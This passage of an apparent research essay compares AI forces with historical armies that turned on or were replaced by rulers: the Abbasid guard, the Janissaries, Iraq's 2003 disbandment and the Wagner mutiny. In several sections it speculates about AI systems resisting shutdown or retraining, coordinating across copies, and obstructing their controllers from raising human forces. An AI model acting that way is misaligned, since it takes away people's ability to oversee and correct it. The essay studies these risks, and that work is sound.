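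After the Abbasids lost power, later Muslim rulers continued al-Mu'tasim's practice of buying foreign boys and training them as soldiers, because a man with no family in the country seemed unlikely to plot. In Egypt in 1250, such soldiers killed the heir of the sultan who had bought them and took the throne. They later kept a line of Abbasid caliphs in Cairo, who had even less power than the caliphs under the Buyids.

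### Soldiers and machines

An AI force with singular loyalty resembles the guard as al-Mu'tasim intended it, armed outsiders who owed everything to one man. The guard was still obedient when he died of natural causes in 842, but nineteen years later its officers murdered one of his sons. The sons had inherited the soldiers but could not count on the same personal loyalty. A faction's founder might likewise find that his machines serve him well for life but are less reliable for his successors.

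The comparison is weaker on motives, since pay and land do not motivate machines. But the Turkish commanders also feared that the caliph would remove them, and this fear drove the murder of 861, the choice of caliph in 862 and the plot of 870. An AI system with goals of its own might have a similar reason to resist, since its controllers could retrain it or switch it off. If so, a leader would be in most danger when he started to prepare a replacement, as al-Mutawakkil was when he sent for the letters about Wasif's estates.

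The guard's internal quarrels helped destroy several caliphs, but they also gave al-Muhtadi a chance to oppose its officers. Copies of a single AI system might have no ill-paid rank and file and no rival generals. If so, nobody would petition the leader, offering to protect him from the officers. He would also lack the riots and threats that warned the caliphs. Even systems from different developers might not stay divided for long. Bayakbak and Musa realized in one conversation that they were in the same danger, and AI systems that can exchange messages might do so just as quickly.

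A faction that relied on AI enforcers would also find it harder to regain control as al-Muwaffaq did. The Turkish commanders never made one of themselves caliph. They needed an Abbasid to whom people would swear allegiance, which gave the family bargaining power even when it was weakest. AI systems that already ran the police and the tax offices might depend less on a human ruler, particularly once citizens were used to obeying them. Al-Muwaffaq could also wait, and he outlived Musa by fourteen years. An AI system does not grow old, and its operators, or the system itself, can replace the machines it loses in a war.

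## The Ottoman destruction of the Janissaries in 1826

In June 1826 the Ottoman sultan Mahmud II destroyed the Janissaries, the infantry corps that had helped to depose several of his predecessors. The Abbasid caliphs had failed to do the same to their Turkish guard. Mahmud ruled until he died in 1839, but he had prepared much better for the fight than for the years after it, and in 1833 he had to let Russian soldiers protect his capital.

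The Janissaries had begun as outsiders, much like the caliphs' guard. Ottoman officials took boys from Christian families, converted them to Islam and trained most of them as infantry. One early decree set the rate at one boy for every forty households. Şimşek (2015), in *The Grand Strategy of the Ottoman Empire, 1826-1841*, explains that the Janissaries lived in barracks, largely apart from the rest of society, which made them suitable as guards loyal only to the dynasty. Officials probably stopped taking boys in the early 1700s, because the system could no longer supply enough men for longer wars. The corps gradually filled with townsmen. According to *Arming the State*, most Janissaries by Mahmud's time were shopkeepers who held a Janissary pay ticket, and people bought and sold these tickets as investments.

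Few Janissaries went to war. In 1791 the government wanted 30,000 men from its salaried troops to fight Russia. The Janissaries said they could muster 6,000, and a report to the sultan predicted that at most 1,000 of those would reach the front. But the change that weakened the corps as an army also gave it more political power, because men with relatives and customers all over Istanbul could bring out a crowd. They also made alliances with clerics and palace factions. Janissaries helped overthrow and kill one sultan in 1622 and depose another in 1703.

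### Selim III's second army

Selim III, who became sultan in 1789, tried to bypass the Janissaries by building another army. Shaw (1965), in *The Nizam-i Cedid Army under Sultan Selim III 1789-1807*, stresses that Selim created it entirely outside the older corps. By 1806 it had about 25,000 men on its rolls, used European drill, and had its own treasury.

Selim's new taxes were unpopular, and local magnates in the Balkans fiercely resisted his regiments. In May 1807 the Janissaries and the guards of the Bosphorus forts rebelled, with the support of the deputy grand vizier and the şeyhülislam, the empire's chief religious authority. Selim could not organise a response, and his new regiments in the capital stayed idle. The rebels deposed him and ended his reforms, and his successor had him killed the following year.

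Selim had a trained replacement force nearby, but that was not enough, because the officials and clerics who could have made an attack on the Janissaries look lawful had joined his opponents.

Mahmud came to the throne in July 1808 with the help of a provincial warlord, who became his grand vizier, and the two immediately started a new corps on Selim's model. In November the Janissaries killed the vizier and attacked the palace. Mahmud's warships shelled Janissary positions in the city, and the fires drew many rebels away to save their families and property. He also had his half-brother, the previous sultan, killed, which left the rebels with no other man of the dynasty to put on the throne. After three days of fighting, the two sides made a truce that let Mahmud keep his throne but made him give up the new troops, so the Janissaries could still block military reform.

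### Eighteen years of preparation

Historians disagree about how early Mahmud decided to destroy the Janissaries. Shaw treated the whole period from 1808 as preparation, while Howard Reed, who wrote a thesis on the event, thought Mahmud concentrated on destroying the corps only from the end of 1822. Şimşek doubts that anyone can tell, because any such plan would have been too secret to write down.

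Mahmud's early attempts to control the corps went badly. In 1814 a commander he had appointed began executing and arresting troublesome officers, and in 1815 fifteen junior officers seized and killed the commander. Mahmud backed down. In 1821 he proposed European tactics for all his troops, but withdrew the plan when the Janissaries objected. He also had to let two of their officers sit in the imperial council.

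Mahmud made more progress outside the corps. The artillerymen had sided with the Janissaries in 1808, so he paid them better and reformed their units, which by 1826 had 14,400 men on paper. He subdued the provincial strongmen one by one, until only Mehmed Ali, the governor of Egypt, had comparable power. In November 1825 he appointed a new şeyhülislam whom he expected to win over the clerics. A French observer reported that the palace had also bought 50,000 muskets from Liège and stored them in secret.

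Promotion within the corps went by seniority, so Mahmud could not control it, but he could dismiss people. An Ottoman official recalled in the 1850s that Mahmud had gradually removed the best officers and made friends of them, "leaving only the stupid ones in command". Ağa Hüseyin Pasha, a former commander of the Janissaries, became one of his most important allies.

Mahmud waited until then to try again to create new troops. In late May 1826 he announced a force of musketeers made up of 150 men from each of the 51 Janissary companies in the capital. With officers, it would number 8,109. *Arming the State* explains this choice as an attempt to avoid the clash that had ruined Selim. Mahmud also got written approval for the plan, with 209 signatures, about 140 of them from Janissary officers. The organisers described the drill as Egyptian, and so Muslim, to head off complaints about infidel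 methods.

If the Janissaries complied with the scheme, Mahmud would get a disciplined force from their own ranks. If they rebelled, they would break a signed agreement that the clergy had blessed, and he was ready to fight them.

The Janissaries rebelled on the night of 14 June, two days after the drill began. They sacked the houses of officials they blamed for it, but most of the owners had already left after a warning from the palace. The next day the clerics ruled that it was lawful to fight the rebels, and Mahmud brought out the banner of the Prophet Muhammad. Theological students and other residents joined his troops. One chronicler counted more than 10,000 men on the sultan's side, and Şimşek estimates that perhaps 3,000 Janissaries fought against them. The artillerymen refused to join the rebels. Ağa Hüseyin's men broke down the barracks gate with cannon and set the buildings on fire.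 According to one account, the fighting lasted 41 minutes.

The killing went on much longer, and figures for the dead vary widely. The Ottoman official who described the removal of the good officers said about 800 men were "regularly tried and executed", while the British ambassador eventually put the death toll at 8,000. The government also exiled some 20,000 people from Istanbul as suspected sympathisers. Some Janissary troops survived in the provinces into the 1840s.

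The new musketeers contributed little to this victory. They had drilled for only three days and came from the same companies that Mahmud was attacking. The gunners, mercenaries and armed civilians won it. Mahmud's fallback capacity in June 1826 included plenty of men who could defeat the Janissaries but hardly any who could take over their work. Unlike Selim, who had built a replacement force but neglected the alliance he needed to use it, Mahmud had built the alliance and neglected the replacement. He survived the day but had no proper army afterwards.

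Mahmud also faced a fairly weak opponent. The Janissaries had few fighters in the capital, and other troops already did much of the empire's fighting. Of the 50,000 soldiers the government assembled against Greek rebels in 1823, about 31,000 were Albanian mercenaries.

### The years without an army

Abolishing the corps left the empire "temporarily defenceless against foreign attack", as Levy (1971) puts it in *The Officer Corps in Sultan Mahmud II's New Ottoman Army, 1826-39*. It also left Istanbul without much of its police, since the Janissaries had done that work too. Mahmud hurriedly enrolled soldiers before he had anyone to lead them.

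Mehmed Ali had done this in the better order, training officers before he recruited ordinary soldiers. By Levy's account, he set a French colonel to train 500 young men at Aswan, far from Cairo, in 1816, and recruited soldiers only three years later, once the school had produced a thousand officers. Şimşek dates the start of the training to 1820 and the first conscription to 1822, but gives the same order.

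In August 1826 Mahmud asked Mehmed Ali, who had good officers, to send him twelve. Mehmed Ali did not want a stronger sultan, and replied that his officers were not yet "sufficiently prepared". European governments were mostly hostile because of the Greek revolt, and Mahmud's ministers would not give foreigners command. When a French general offered to lead the army without pay, the ministers offered him a post as an instructor instead. The Europeans who did take such posts were mostly former privates and sergeants. One former corporal invented a triangular formation and drilled his platoons in it to please an admiral who liked novelty.

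Mahmud chose courtiers and his ministers' household slaves for senior posts. He knew these commanders and could expect their loyalty, but few of them knew how to manoeuvre an army. An officers' school opened only in 1834, and its superintendent thought nobody should take it seriously before October 1837.

| Date | Troops of the new army |
|---|---|
| June 1826, as first planned | 12,000 |
| End of 1826, on paper | about 25,000 |
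| July 1827, infantry on paper | 24,986 |
| September 1828, on one muster roll | 13,283 infantry and 1,166 cavalry |
| February 1837, actual strength | about 47,000 |

Şimşek, who collected these figures from Ottoman registers and earlier studies, thinks the roll of 1828 covers only part of the army. By 1837 the army had taken in about 161,000 conscripts, more than three times the number then serving. The rest had died, deserted or left.

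War came within two years. In October 1827 British, French and Russian ships destroyed the Ottoman and Egyptian fleet at Navarino, in Greece. Mahmud responded by repudiating a treaty with Russia and closing the straits to foreign shipping, although Mehmed Ali advised him to enlarge his army before fighting anyone. In May 1828 the Russians invaded the Ottoman lands north of the Danube, deploying about 115,000 men on the Balkan front. Ottoman garrisons held out that year, but in June 1829 the main field army collapsed at the battle of Külefçe, and in August the city of Edirne (Adrianople), on the road to Istanbul, surrendered without a fight. The Russians who took it were few and sick. An 1854 Spectator review of a history of the war by the Prussian officer Helmuth von Moltke put their number at 20,000 and said the Ottoman government had believed there were 60,000. The peace treaty of September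 1829 assured Greek independence and imposed a huge indemnity on the Ottomans.

The abolition probably doesn't explain all of this. The empire had already lost territory to Russia in 1812, when it still had the Janissaries, and Russia was far richer. Egypt is a fairer comparison because its revenue was similar. By Şimşek's figures, Mehmed Ali's revenue was about £3.4 million in 1826, and the sultan's was about £3.3 million in 1827. Mehmed Ali's main advantage was that he had started training his army several years earlier.

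### Russian protection

Mahmud had relied on Mehmed Ali before they became enemies. In 1824, while the Janissaries still existed, he had asked for Egyptian troops to fight the Greek rebels. In 1827 Mehmed Ali asked for Syria as compensation for his losses, and Mahmud refused. In November 1831 the Egyptians invaded Syria with about 25,000 regular soldiers under Mehmed Ali's son Ibrahim. They beat one Ottoman army near Homs and a second at the Beylan pass, and on 21 December 1832 they met a third near Konya, in central Anatolia. The Ottomans had 53,000 to 65,000 men, many of them irregulars, against 15,000 to 20,000 trained Egyptians. The Ottoman army disintegrated, and the Egyptians captured its commander.

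Mahmud now had no substantial force between Ibrahim and the capital. He asked Britain for help but got no firm commitment. On 2 February 1833 he accepted an offer of help from Russia, whose army had threatened Istanbul less than four years earlier. Between February and April about 14,000 Russian soldiers landed and camped on the Asian side of the city.

Ibrahim did not attack, but Mahmud had to make concessions to both his enemy and his protector. In May he granted Mehmed Ali and Ibrahim the government of Syria and Crete, as well as Egypt and the Hijaz, and left them the district of Adana with its timber. In July he signed the treaty of Hünkâr İskelesi, promising to close the Dardanelles to foreign warships if anyone attacked Russia. Within seven years of ending his dependence on the Janissaries, Mahmud had come to depend on a Russian army camped across the water from his capital.

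This dependence did not become permanent, partly because Russia had rivals. In 1839 the Egyptians beat Mahmud's army again, at Nizib, but this time European powers helped his successor's government, which recovered Syria by 1841. Having several possible protectors gave the Ottomans better alternatives than having only one. The Ottoman army also improved, and in 1853 and 1854 it won a series of battles against the Russians on the Danube before British and French troops joined the fighting.

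Mahmud controlled his new army, but not completely. Hüsrev Pasha, its commander from 1827, placed seventy or eighty of his own former slaves in the highest ranks. He also opposed the officers' school, ostensibly because of the cost. According to Levy, Mahmud waited until his ministers had gathered to receive a Persian ambassador, then presented the plan to them all so that Hüsrev could hardly object. The school was then presented as a battalion of the Guards to keep Hüsrev from interfering. By early 1838, Mahmud had ended Hüsrev's dominance without a battle. His successors were less secure. In 1876, the war minister and the head of the military academy helped depose Abdülaziz, one of Mahmud's sons.

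### Replacing an army by copying

A faction that replaced its enforcers with AI might have a much shorter period of weakness than Mahmud did. His worst shortage was of officers, because each one needed separate training and there was hardly anybody to provide it. Once developers have trained an AI system to plan a campaign or run a tax office, they can copy it onto as many suitable computers as they have. Replacing clerks might then take days. Infantry would take longer because factories would have to build the robots, but a faction could stockpile these while its human soldiers were still on duty.

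A ruler who expected several years of weakness like those after 1826 would think hard before dismissing an army, or would at least keep the old one until the new one was fit to fight. If the new force could reach full strength within a week, the ruler would have much less to fear from neighbours and much less need of a protector. The military argument for keeping the human soldiers would then be weak, and a faction that already wanted to be rid of them might not look for another reason to keep them.

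But being able to replace the old force quickly does not help the faction override the new one. Mahmud was able to destroy the Janissaries because he had gunners and mercenaries who were separate from them and willing to fight them. He still had several armed bodies after 1826. A report from late 1827 lists 9,000 gunners, 2,500 guards and 8,000 household soldiers of the great officials, alongside 25,000 men of the new infantry. A faction that copied its AI system a million times would still have no independent force to use against it, since the copies would probably share the same faults.

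Speed could also hide the problem for longer. The faults of Mahmud's army showed early, in the defeats of 1829 and 1832, when he still had time to correct them. An AI force might defend the borders perfectly from its first day, so no defeat would lead the faction to question its decision to dismiss its soldiers. If the force later stopped obeying, the faction might look for a foreign protector, as Mahmud did. That protector would need an army that was strong enough to fight the faction's machines and did not run on copies of the same system.

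## Disbanding the Iraqi army in 2003 and rebuilding it

In May 2003 L. Paul Bremer, a former American ambassador, abolished the Iraqi army. The United States and its allies had invaded Iraq that March and overthrown its dictator, Saddam Hussein, and Bremer had arrived in Baghdad eleven days before the order to head the occupation government, the Coalition Provisional Authority. Like Mahmud II in 1826, he got rid of the old force before he had a new one. The US military then spent eight years and almost $25 billion building new Iraqi forces, according to Denn's *Muddling Through*, and much of what it built collapsed in 2014.

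The argument for irreversible dependence depends on a faction being unable to recruit, train and equip new people in time. Iraq is a useful test of this because those rebuilding its army had a great deal of money and wanted to finish quickly.

### What the two orders abolished

Bremer first targeted the Ba'ath Party, through which Saddam had ruled. It had about two million members, many of whom had joined to keep a job. On 16 May, the Coalition Provisional Authority's Order 1, *De-Ba'athification of Iraqi Society* (2003), dismissed everyone in the party's top four ranks and banned them from public employment. It also required officials to interview the top three layers of managers in every ministry, university and hospital, and to dismiss any who were full party members, even if they held no senior rank.

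Estimates of how many people lost their jobs differ widely. *Hard Lessons* (2009), a history by the US inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction (SIGIR), reports that American intelligence agencies had expected the ban on the top four ranks to affect about 20,000 people. *Occupying Iraq* (2009), a history by the American research organisation RAND, gives a figure of 30,000 senior members. Pfiffner's *US Blunders in Iraq* (2010) puts the total at 85,000 to 100,000, including 40,000 schoolteachers, and says the Health Ministry lost a third of its staff and eight of its twelve most senior officials.

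Order 2 followed on 23 May. The annex to the Coalition Provisional Authority's *Dissolution of Entities* (2003) lists what Bremer dissolved: the Ministry of Defence, the intelligence services, the army, navy and air force, the Republican Guard, Saddam's bodyguards, several militias and the National Olympic Committee. Bremer released all conscripts, cancelled all ranks and dismissed the employees with effect from 16 April, five weeks earlier. He promised termination payments without stating the amount, but excluded senior party members, and he presumed that every officer from colonel upwards was one unless the officer could prove otherwise.

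SIGIR counts some 500,000 men put out of work, about 300,000 of them conscripts. Pfiffner's figure is 720,000 because he includes 285,000 staff of the Interior Ministry, which ran the police. That appears to be a mistake, since the ministry is not in the annex listing the dissolved institutions. Jay Garner, the retired general who ran the occupation before Bremer, had persuaded Bremer to take it off the list.

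The police therefore still existed legally, but most officers had gone home. When Bremer arrived, an American adviser told him that Baghdad had about 4,000 poorly trained officers on duty, armed only with pistols.

### Who made the decision

On 10 March, before the invasion, President George W. Bush had approved a policy of keeping part of the army, which his defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, favoured. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, had set out the arguments for and against keeping it. The army had discipline, vehicles and skilled people, and it made little sense to put thousands of soldiers out of work, but it was also corrupt and brutal.

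By 17 April American commanders could find no organised Iraqi units. Walter Slocombe, soon to be Bremer's adviser on defence, drafted an order to dissolve the army and build another. According to *Occupying Iraq*, the draft went to Rumsfeld and several other officials on 10 May, and the final version went to Rumsfeld on 19 May. Three days later Bremer described the plan to Bush and the National Security Council by video link. Nobody objected, and Bremer signed the order the next day.

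Several people who might have objected to the order said afterwards that they had hardly known about it. Colin Powell, the secretary of state and a former general, told SIGIR that he had asked the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether the military knew, and that the vice-chairman had answered "Hell, no!" General David McKiernan, who commanded the ground forces, denied having seen the order, although a colonel remembered McKiernan's staff accepting it by telephone. Bush told a biographer in 2006 that the policy had been to keep the army intact, and that this "didn't happen".

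Pfiffner suspects that Vice-President Dick Cheney was behind the decision, largely because Cheney's office rarely leaked and nobody in the White House came forward to defend it. That silence is weak evidence, and the surviving memos suggest that Bremer, Slocombe and Rumsfeld were responsible and that the president was briefed and did not object. The US government dismissed half a million men without holding a meeting to compare the new plan with the old one.

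### Whether there was still an army to dissolve

Bremer has always denied disbanding the army. He told Lopez in an interview for National Review that "there was no army to 'disband'" because the soldiers had already gone home, and Slocombe agreed. Looters had stripped the barracks of wiring, plumbing and even bricks. Most of the rank and file were conscripts, many of them Shi'ites who had served under mainly Sunni officers, and Slocombe thought the Americans would have had to drag them out of their houses to bring them back. The old army also had about 11,000 generals, compared with roughly 300 in the US Army, though the Iraqi figure apparently includes colonels and men who had effectively retired.

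Bremer and Slocombe also had a political reason, which was to convince Iraqis that Saddam's instruments of repression were not coming back. Britain's official Iraq Inquiry records that at a meeting on 16 May some Iraqi politicians asked Bremer to extend his purge to the army and the security services.

Their critics reply that the soldiers had gone home because the Americans told them to. For months before and during the invasion, American aircraft had dropped leaflets urging Iraqi troops not to fight. According to Pfiffner, the leaflets promised that soldiers who complied could serve in the army after Saddam. Colonel John Agoglia, an American liaison officer, told Slocombe that the Iraqis "did exactly what we asked" and were waiting for a recall. General John Abizaid, the deputy commander for the region, had already approached former Iraqi generals and found them willing. By one intelligence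 estimate, most of the army could have come back within two weeks.

The best-known evidence for this view is a list of 137,000 former soldiers, which Iraqi officers compiled while in touch with Paul Hughes, an American colonel. Pfiffner describes these men as applicants to return to their posts, but *Occupying Iraq* describes them as applicants for a $20 emergency payment. If they applied only for the payment, the list doesn't show that they were willing to serve again. It does show that the army's own officers could still reach a large part of it six weeks after it had supposedly ceased to exist.

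No Iraqi division could have reported for duty in May 2003, and some of the conscripts would probably never have returned. But many soldiers still knew each other's names, ranks and abilities after the looting, and a recall would have drawn on that knowledge. It might also have put some brutal officers back in command, and nobody can know how well such an army would have behaved.

### Building the new army

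Bremer told Paul Eaton, the general in charge of training, that he would recall only three divisions of the army, and would do so over two years rather than three months. The plan was for about 12,000 trained soldiers after one year and roughly 40,000 by early 2006. They were to defend the borders and stay out of internal security.

Eaton had learned of his assignment on 9 May, two weeks before the old army was abolished. His first difficulty was a shortage of instructors. The Pentagon's contractors could plan courses and run offices, but their contract did not cover drill instructors. Eaton's own staff of 18 was too small to provide them, and the US command never ordered its units to provide any. British and Australian officers helped, and an American division lent seven officers for two weeks.

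As the insurgency grew, Rumsfeld ordered in September 2003 that all 27 planned battalions be ready by September 2004, two years early. The programme's cost rose from $173 million to just over $2.2 billion. In October, five months after approving the Iraqi soldiers' dismissal, he asked Bremer whether each American division could recruit and train a brigade "of former soldiers" every quarter.

The actual army remained small. By the end of 2003 its first battalions were working alongside American divisions, and Eaton expected to have one complete brigade by April 2004 and eight more by October. American commanders had also started raising local units, the Iraqi Civil Defense Corps, which had light weapons and little training and relied on nearby American troops for support. Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, who led the American forces in Iraq, later called some of the training superb and some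 "absolutely abysmal".

The police grew much faster than the new army. More than 15,000 had returned to duty by mid-July 2003, and 32,000 by August, about half the number Bremer's advisers thought the country needed. According to several colleagues, Bernard Kerik, the American in charge of the police, went out on raids and neglected the budget, so nobody ordered basic equipment. The main training programme did not begin until late November. In December the police had 29 per cent of the uniforms they needed and 2,500 vehicles, few of which had headlights.

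Official reports made these forces look more effective than they were, because officials measured progress by the number of men they had trained. *Occupying Iraq* calls these figures "virtually useless" for judging performance. Officials had no comparable figure for whether the trained police would leave their stations, and they seldom compared the training numbers with crime, insurgent attacks or how safe Iraqis felt.

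### The refusals of April 2004

In April 2004 American marines attacked Fallujah, a city west of Baghdad that Sunni insurgents held, while Shi'ite militiamen revolted elsewhere. The American command ordered the new army's second battalion to man checkpoints around Fallujah. Two of its five companies were on leave, and the other three set out by truck with ten American advisers they had just met.

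In a Shi'ite district of Baghdad, a crowd stopped the convoy and told the soldiers that it was immoral to attack fellow Iraqis. Someone opened fire and wounded seven soldiers, and the convoy turned back. That night the Americans sent helicopters instead. About 70 soldiers protested on the landing ground, and the senior American adviser called off the move. Eaton dismissed the 70 and replaced the battalion commander and three company commanders. The soldiers said they had not signed up to fight Iraqis, and their army had indeed been created to defend the borders.

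The refusals went well beyond this battalion. Time reported that locals in Sadr City, a poor district of Baghdad, warned members of one Civil Defense Corps battalion to stay away from work, and that an officer who turned up knew he "wouldn't have much company". Major General Martin Dempsey, who commanded the American division in Baghdad, estimated that about half of the new security forces had stood firm, roughly 40 per cent had walked off the job because of intimidation, and 10 per cent had worked against the Americans.

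Dempsey's figures are rough, but they show how misleading headcount can be. The various forces had more than 200,000 men by then. A commander who counted on all of them would have had about 100,000, and would have faced some 20,000 on the other side.

The Americans had already begun to reorganise. In January 2004 the National Security Council decided to widen and speed up training, according to *On Point II*, a US Army history. In March Rumsfeld moved the army and police programmes from Bremer's civilians to the military. The numbers rose, but the quality improved much more slowly. Steven Casteel, who had replaced Kerik, wrote in April that the police had no mid-level or senior leadership.

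### Mosul, June 2014

For a time the larger investment seemed to work. SIGIR concluded in early 2009 that Iraq's forces had achieved "substantial operational capabilities", though doubts remained about the units' readiness. By then the Americans had fought beside these forces for years, supplying much of the air support, transport and intelligence. The last American combat troops left in December 2011.

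In June 2014 fighters of the Islamic State, a jihadist group that had grown out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, captured Mosul, the country's second-largest city, in a few days. On paper, the government's soldiers and police there greatly outnumbered the attackers. Many fled, leaving their vehicles and weapons behind, and several divisions stopped functioning. NSI's *Building Partner Capacity* (2018) includes a question from the American military to outside experts, which took as its starting point the "enormous resources" spent on a force much of which had collapsed.

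Some of the missing soldiers had been on the army's payroll without serving. In November 2014 the prime minister, Haider al-Abadi, announced that an investigation had found 50,000 of these "ghost soldiers". An officer could invent a soldier and keep his wages, or let a real one stay at home in return for part of his pay. The ghost soldiers outnumbered the whole army that Bremer had first planned.

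Ghost soldiers account for only part of the defeat, since many real soldiers also ran away. The army had serious political problems that training could not fix. Rayburn, Sobchak and colleagues find in *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War* (2019), the U.S. Army's own history of the war, that most Sunnis had come to regard the government's forces as illegitimate during the civil war of the mid-2000s because of their part in sectarian violence. American leaders nevertheless kept giving those forces more responsibility, which hastened the civil war. Mosul was a mainly Sunni city, so few of its people were likely to risk their lives for that army in 2014.

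A faction could make a similar mistake if it kept 50,000 human reservists on its payroll as insurance against its AI systems but never found out how many would report if called. If the AI systems also ran the payroll, the faction might not know how many of the reservists existed.

### What came back quickly and what did not

The times in the table below come from *Occupying Iraq* and SIGIR, except the last, which is based on the events of 2014. They are measured from Order 2 unless noted otherwise. Some are planned times, which tended to be optimistic.

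| What Iraq needed | Time |
|---|---|
| A basic police course | 8 weeks at the very least |
| The old army's full personnel roster | found about 2 months after Baghdad fell |
| 32,000 police back on duty | about 3 months |
| A large police training programme | about 6 months to begin |
| One complete army brigade | 11 months, as planned in late 2003 |
| 18 battalions with support units and headquarters | 19 months, as planned in July 2003 |
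| Three light divisions | over 2½ years, as first planned |
| An army that would hold together without American troops | still lacking in much of the force after 11 years |

Recruits and rifles are among the faster things to obtain when rebuilding a force. A government with money can advertise for recruits and buy rifles, although someone still has to order them. In early 2004 Bremer also had to raise police pay twice within a few weeks, because the men had little reason to risk their lives for what they were earning.

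Experienced officers take much longer to develop. The new army accepted former officers only up to lieutenant colonel and intended to promote its own generals. If an army won't take senior commanders from the old force, it has to wait twenty years for one with twenty years' service or promote people before they are ready. Foreign advisers can fill some of the gap. Eaton wanted to send majors and colonels to Jordan, whose army he admired, but Iraqi politicians objected that exiled Ba'athists there might influence the officers.

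Supply is slow to rebuild for a similar reason. A battalion can march after a few months' training, but moving and feeding it takes depots, and mechanics and staff officers who have done the work before. The second battalion could not have flown to Fallujah without American helicopters, even if every soldier had been willing to go.

Personnel records take little effort to keep but are hard to replace. Bremer had legally taken over all the dissolved bodies' files, wherever they were, but his officials did not get the full personnel roster until mid-June. Without it, they could not tell whom they owed money. A faction that handed its personnel files to AI systems might face a worse delay if it later wanted to override those systems, because they would hold the addresses of the people it needed.

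It is hard to predict how long units will take to trust each other. A soldier at a checkpoint has to believe that the next company will stay and that the officer who promised ammunition will send it. Soldiers can develop this trust over years of serving together and still lose it overnight.

### The men Bremer dismissed

Within days of Order 2, former soldiers were demonstrating outside Bremer's headquarters for their pay. In Mosul, Iraqi policemen shot one protester dead and wounded three others. Eighteen American soldiers were wounded in the riots of the next two days. Bremer wrote to Rumsfeld in June that he had left about 230,000 officers and sergeants unemployed, and that men with military training and "networks of contacts and loyalties" were a significant threat.

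British officials had warned Slocombe in May that unemployed soldiers had caused crime waves in other countries. He replied that an army was not a tool for solving unemployment. On 23 June, a month after the order, Bremer's administration announced monthly payments roughly equal to the soldiers' old base pay, and the payments began in July. The organised demonstrations stopped, and American military intelligence removed former officers from its list of threats.

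That suggests many of the protesters mainly wanted their wages. But by then insurgent groups were offering young men $100 to kill an American soldier and $500 to disable an armoured vehicle. Most former career soldiers had kept their weapons and had spent weeks not knowing whether anyone would pay them. *Occupying Iraq* judges that this uncertainty may well have helped the insurgency, though it says nobody knows how many of the insurgency's recruits were former soldiers.

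David Petraeus, who commanded the American division in Mosul, told SIGIR that the order had created tens of thousands of enemies, perhaps hundreds of thousands. The higher figure can hardly refer to men who took up arms, but Petraeus had watched anger spread among people whose help he needed. Rayburn and colleagues also conclude that the two orders made the situation "far worse".

About 6,000 career soldiers in the party's top four ranks never received the payments. They had the most reason to be angry and, often, the most experience of command. Some former officers of Saddam's army later became senior commanders of the Islamic State, which the new army faced in 2014.

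Bremer also hired the International Organization for Migration to train the dismissed men and find them civilian jobs, one of the few schemes that might have reduced the violence. The organization withdrew after a bomb destroyed the United Nations headquarters in Baghdad that August, and nobody carried out the contract.

Disbanding the army also made the occupiers more dependent on their own troops. In May 2003 American commanders expected to cut their force to about 30,000 within months. Abizaid, who had taken over the regional command, stopped the withdrawals in July as security worsened. Order 2 was one cause of the worsening security, along with the looting, the disappearance of the police and the small size of the invasion force. But former soldiers who joined the insurgency increased the need for American troops and reduced the number of Iraqis who might replace them.

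A faction that had automated its army could face the same problem. Armed and angry veterans would make it more reliant on its AI systems for protection, and less able to recall those veterans to fight the systems. Some veterans might be glad to fight the machines that had taken their jobs, but not necessarily for the faction that had dismissed them, and they might prefer to remove both. If the faction had dismissed them because it saw them as potential rivals, recalling them would mean arming those rivals when it was weakest.

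This hostility seems partly avoidable. Bremer would probably have faced fewer protests if he had announced the payments along with the order. A faction that kept paying its former soldiers and knew where they lived would have a better chance of getting them back, though their skills would still fade.

### An occupier is not a faction

The comparison has limits, because a domestic faction should manage better than Bremer did in some respects. Bremer was a foreigner who had never worked in the Middle East and did not speak Arabic, and his office was due to close after little more than a year. A domestic faction would know its own army, probably have its personnel files and be able to judge which officers to keep. It would also be dismissing an army that had not just lost a war. It might even keep a few brigades intact, so it would not need to start again.

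American troops in Iraq played the role that AI systems would play for the faction, supplying force while the country had hardly any of its own. The Iraqi government could not have made them leave by force. But American leaders wanted Iraqis to take over, and constantly complained that the handover was too slow. They paid for the training and sent the helicopters. A misaligned AI force would have no such reason to help its employer build a human army, and might have good reason to prevent it. The faction might therefore need the AI force's permission to recruit the soldiers meant to control it.

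## The Wagner mutiny of 2023 and the choice to keep rival forces

A faction that kept its human soldiers would not need its AI systems' permission to recruit more of them. In June 2023, the Wagner Group, a private army funded by the Russian government, mutinied and drove towards Moscow. The government still had its regular army, but hardly any of its units fought the mutineers. President Vladimir Putin stayed in power, and Wagner's leader was dead two months later.

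Soldiers who can rescue a ruler from his other enforcers can usually overthrow him too. A faction deciding whether to keep a human force alongside its AI systems has to compare that risk with the risk of having nobody to send against those systems.

### A private army on the state's payroll

Yevgeny Prigozhin, a former convict turned caterer, founded Wagner in 2014. He owed his fortune to Putin, according to Crisis Group's *Assessing the Wagner Group's Aborted Run on Moscow* (2023). Jack Watling explains in RUSI's *Wagner's March on Moscow Left Unresolved Challenges in its Wake* that most of Wagner's money and equipment came from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, though the group looked independent. After the mutiny, Putin said the state had fully financed Wagner, spending 86 billion roubles (about $1 billion) in the year to May 2023, according to TASS's *Putin says Wagner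 group fully financed by Russian government*. Putin had an obvious reason to play down Wagner's own earnings, and Watling notes that the group also had income from concessions in Africa.

Wagner became valuable after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and ran short of infantry. Putin put off calling up reservists and let Prigozhin recruit in prisons, where he offered pardons to men who signed up. Friends of Europe's *The coup in a teacup* estimates that this gave Wagner about 50,000 soldiers. The army used them as shock troops, and their main battle was for Bakhmut, a town in eastern Ukraine that Russia declared captured in May 2023.

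During the battle Prigozhin accused the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, of starving his men of ammunition. He threatened to pull out unless they sent more. This threat was a form of hold-up, since the army would have struggled to replace Wagner mid-battle. But Prigozhin also depended on the ministry for shells.

In June the ministry told Wagner to sign contracts by 1 July that would put its men under the army's command. Prigozhin refused, but his position was getting worse. The journalists Irina Borogan and Andrei Soldatov, writing for CEPA, an American research organisation, note that the regular army was by then holding off a Ukrainian offensive without him. Watling reports that since January the government had also been creating competitors by telling state companies to set up private armies. Prigozhin acted when he was about to lose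 what he had, like the Turkish officers who killed the caliph al-Mutawakkil in 861.

### The march

On the evening of 23 June Prigozhin announced a "march for justice" against Shoigu and Gerasimov, saying that the army had attacked his camps. The government denied the attack. By morning his men held the headquarters in Rostov-on-Don from which Russian generals ran the war, and an armoured column was driving north. It came within 200 kilometres of Moscow.

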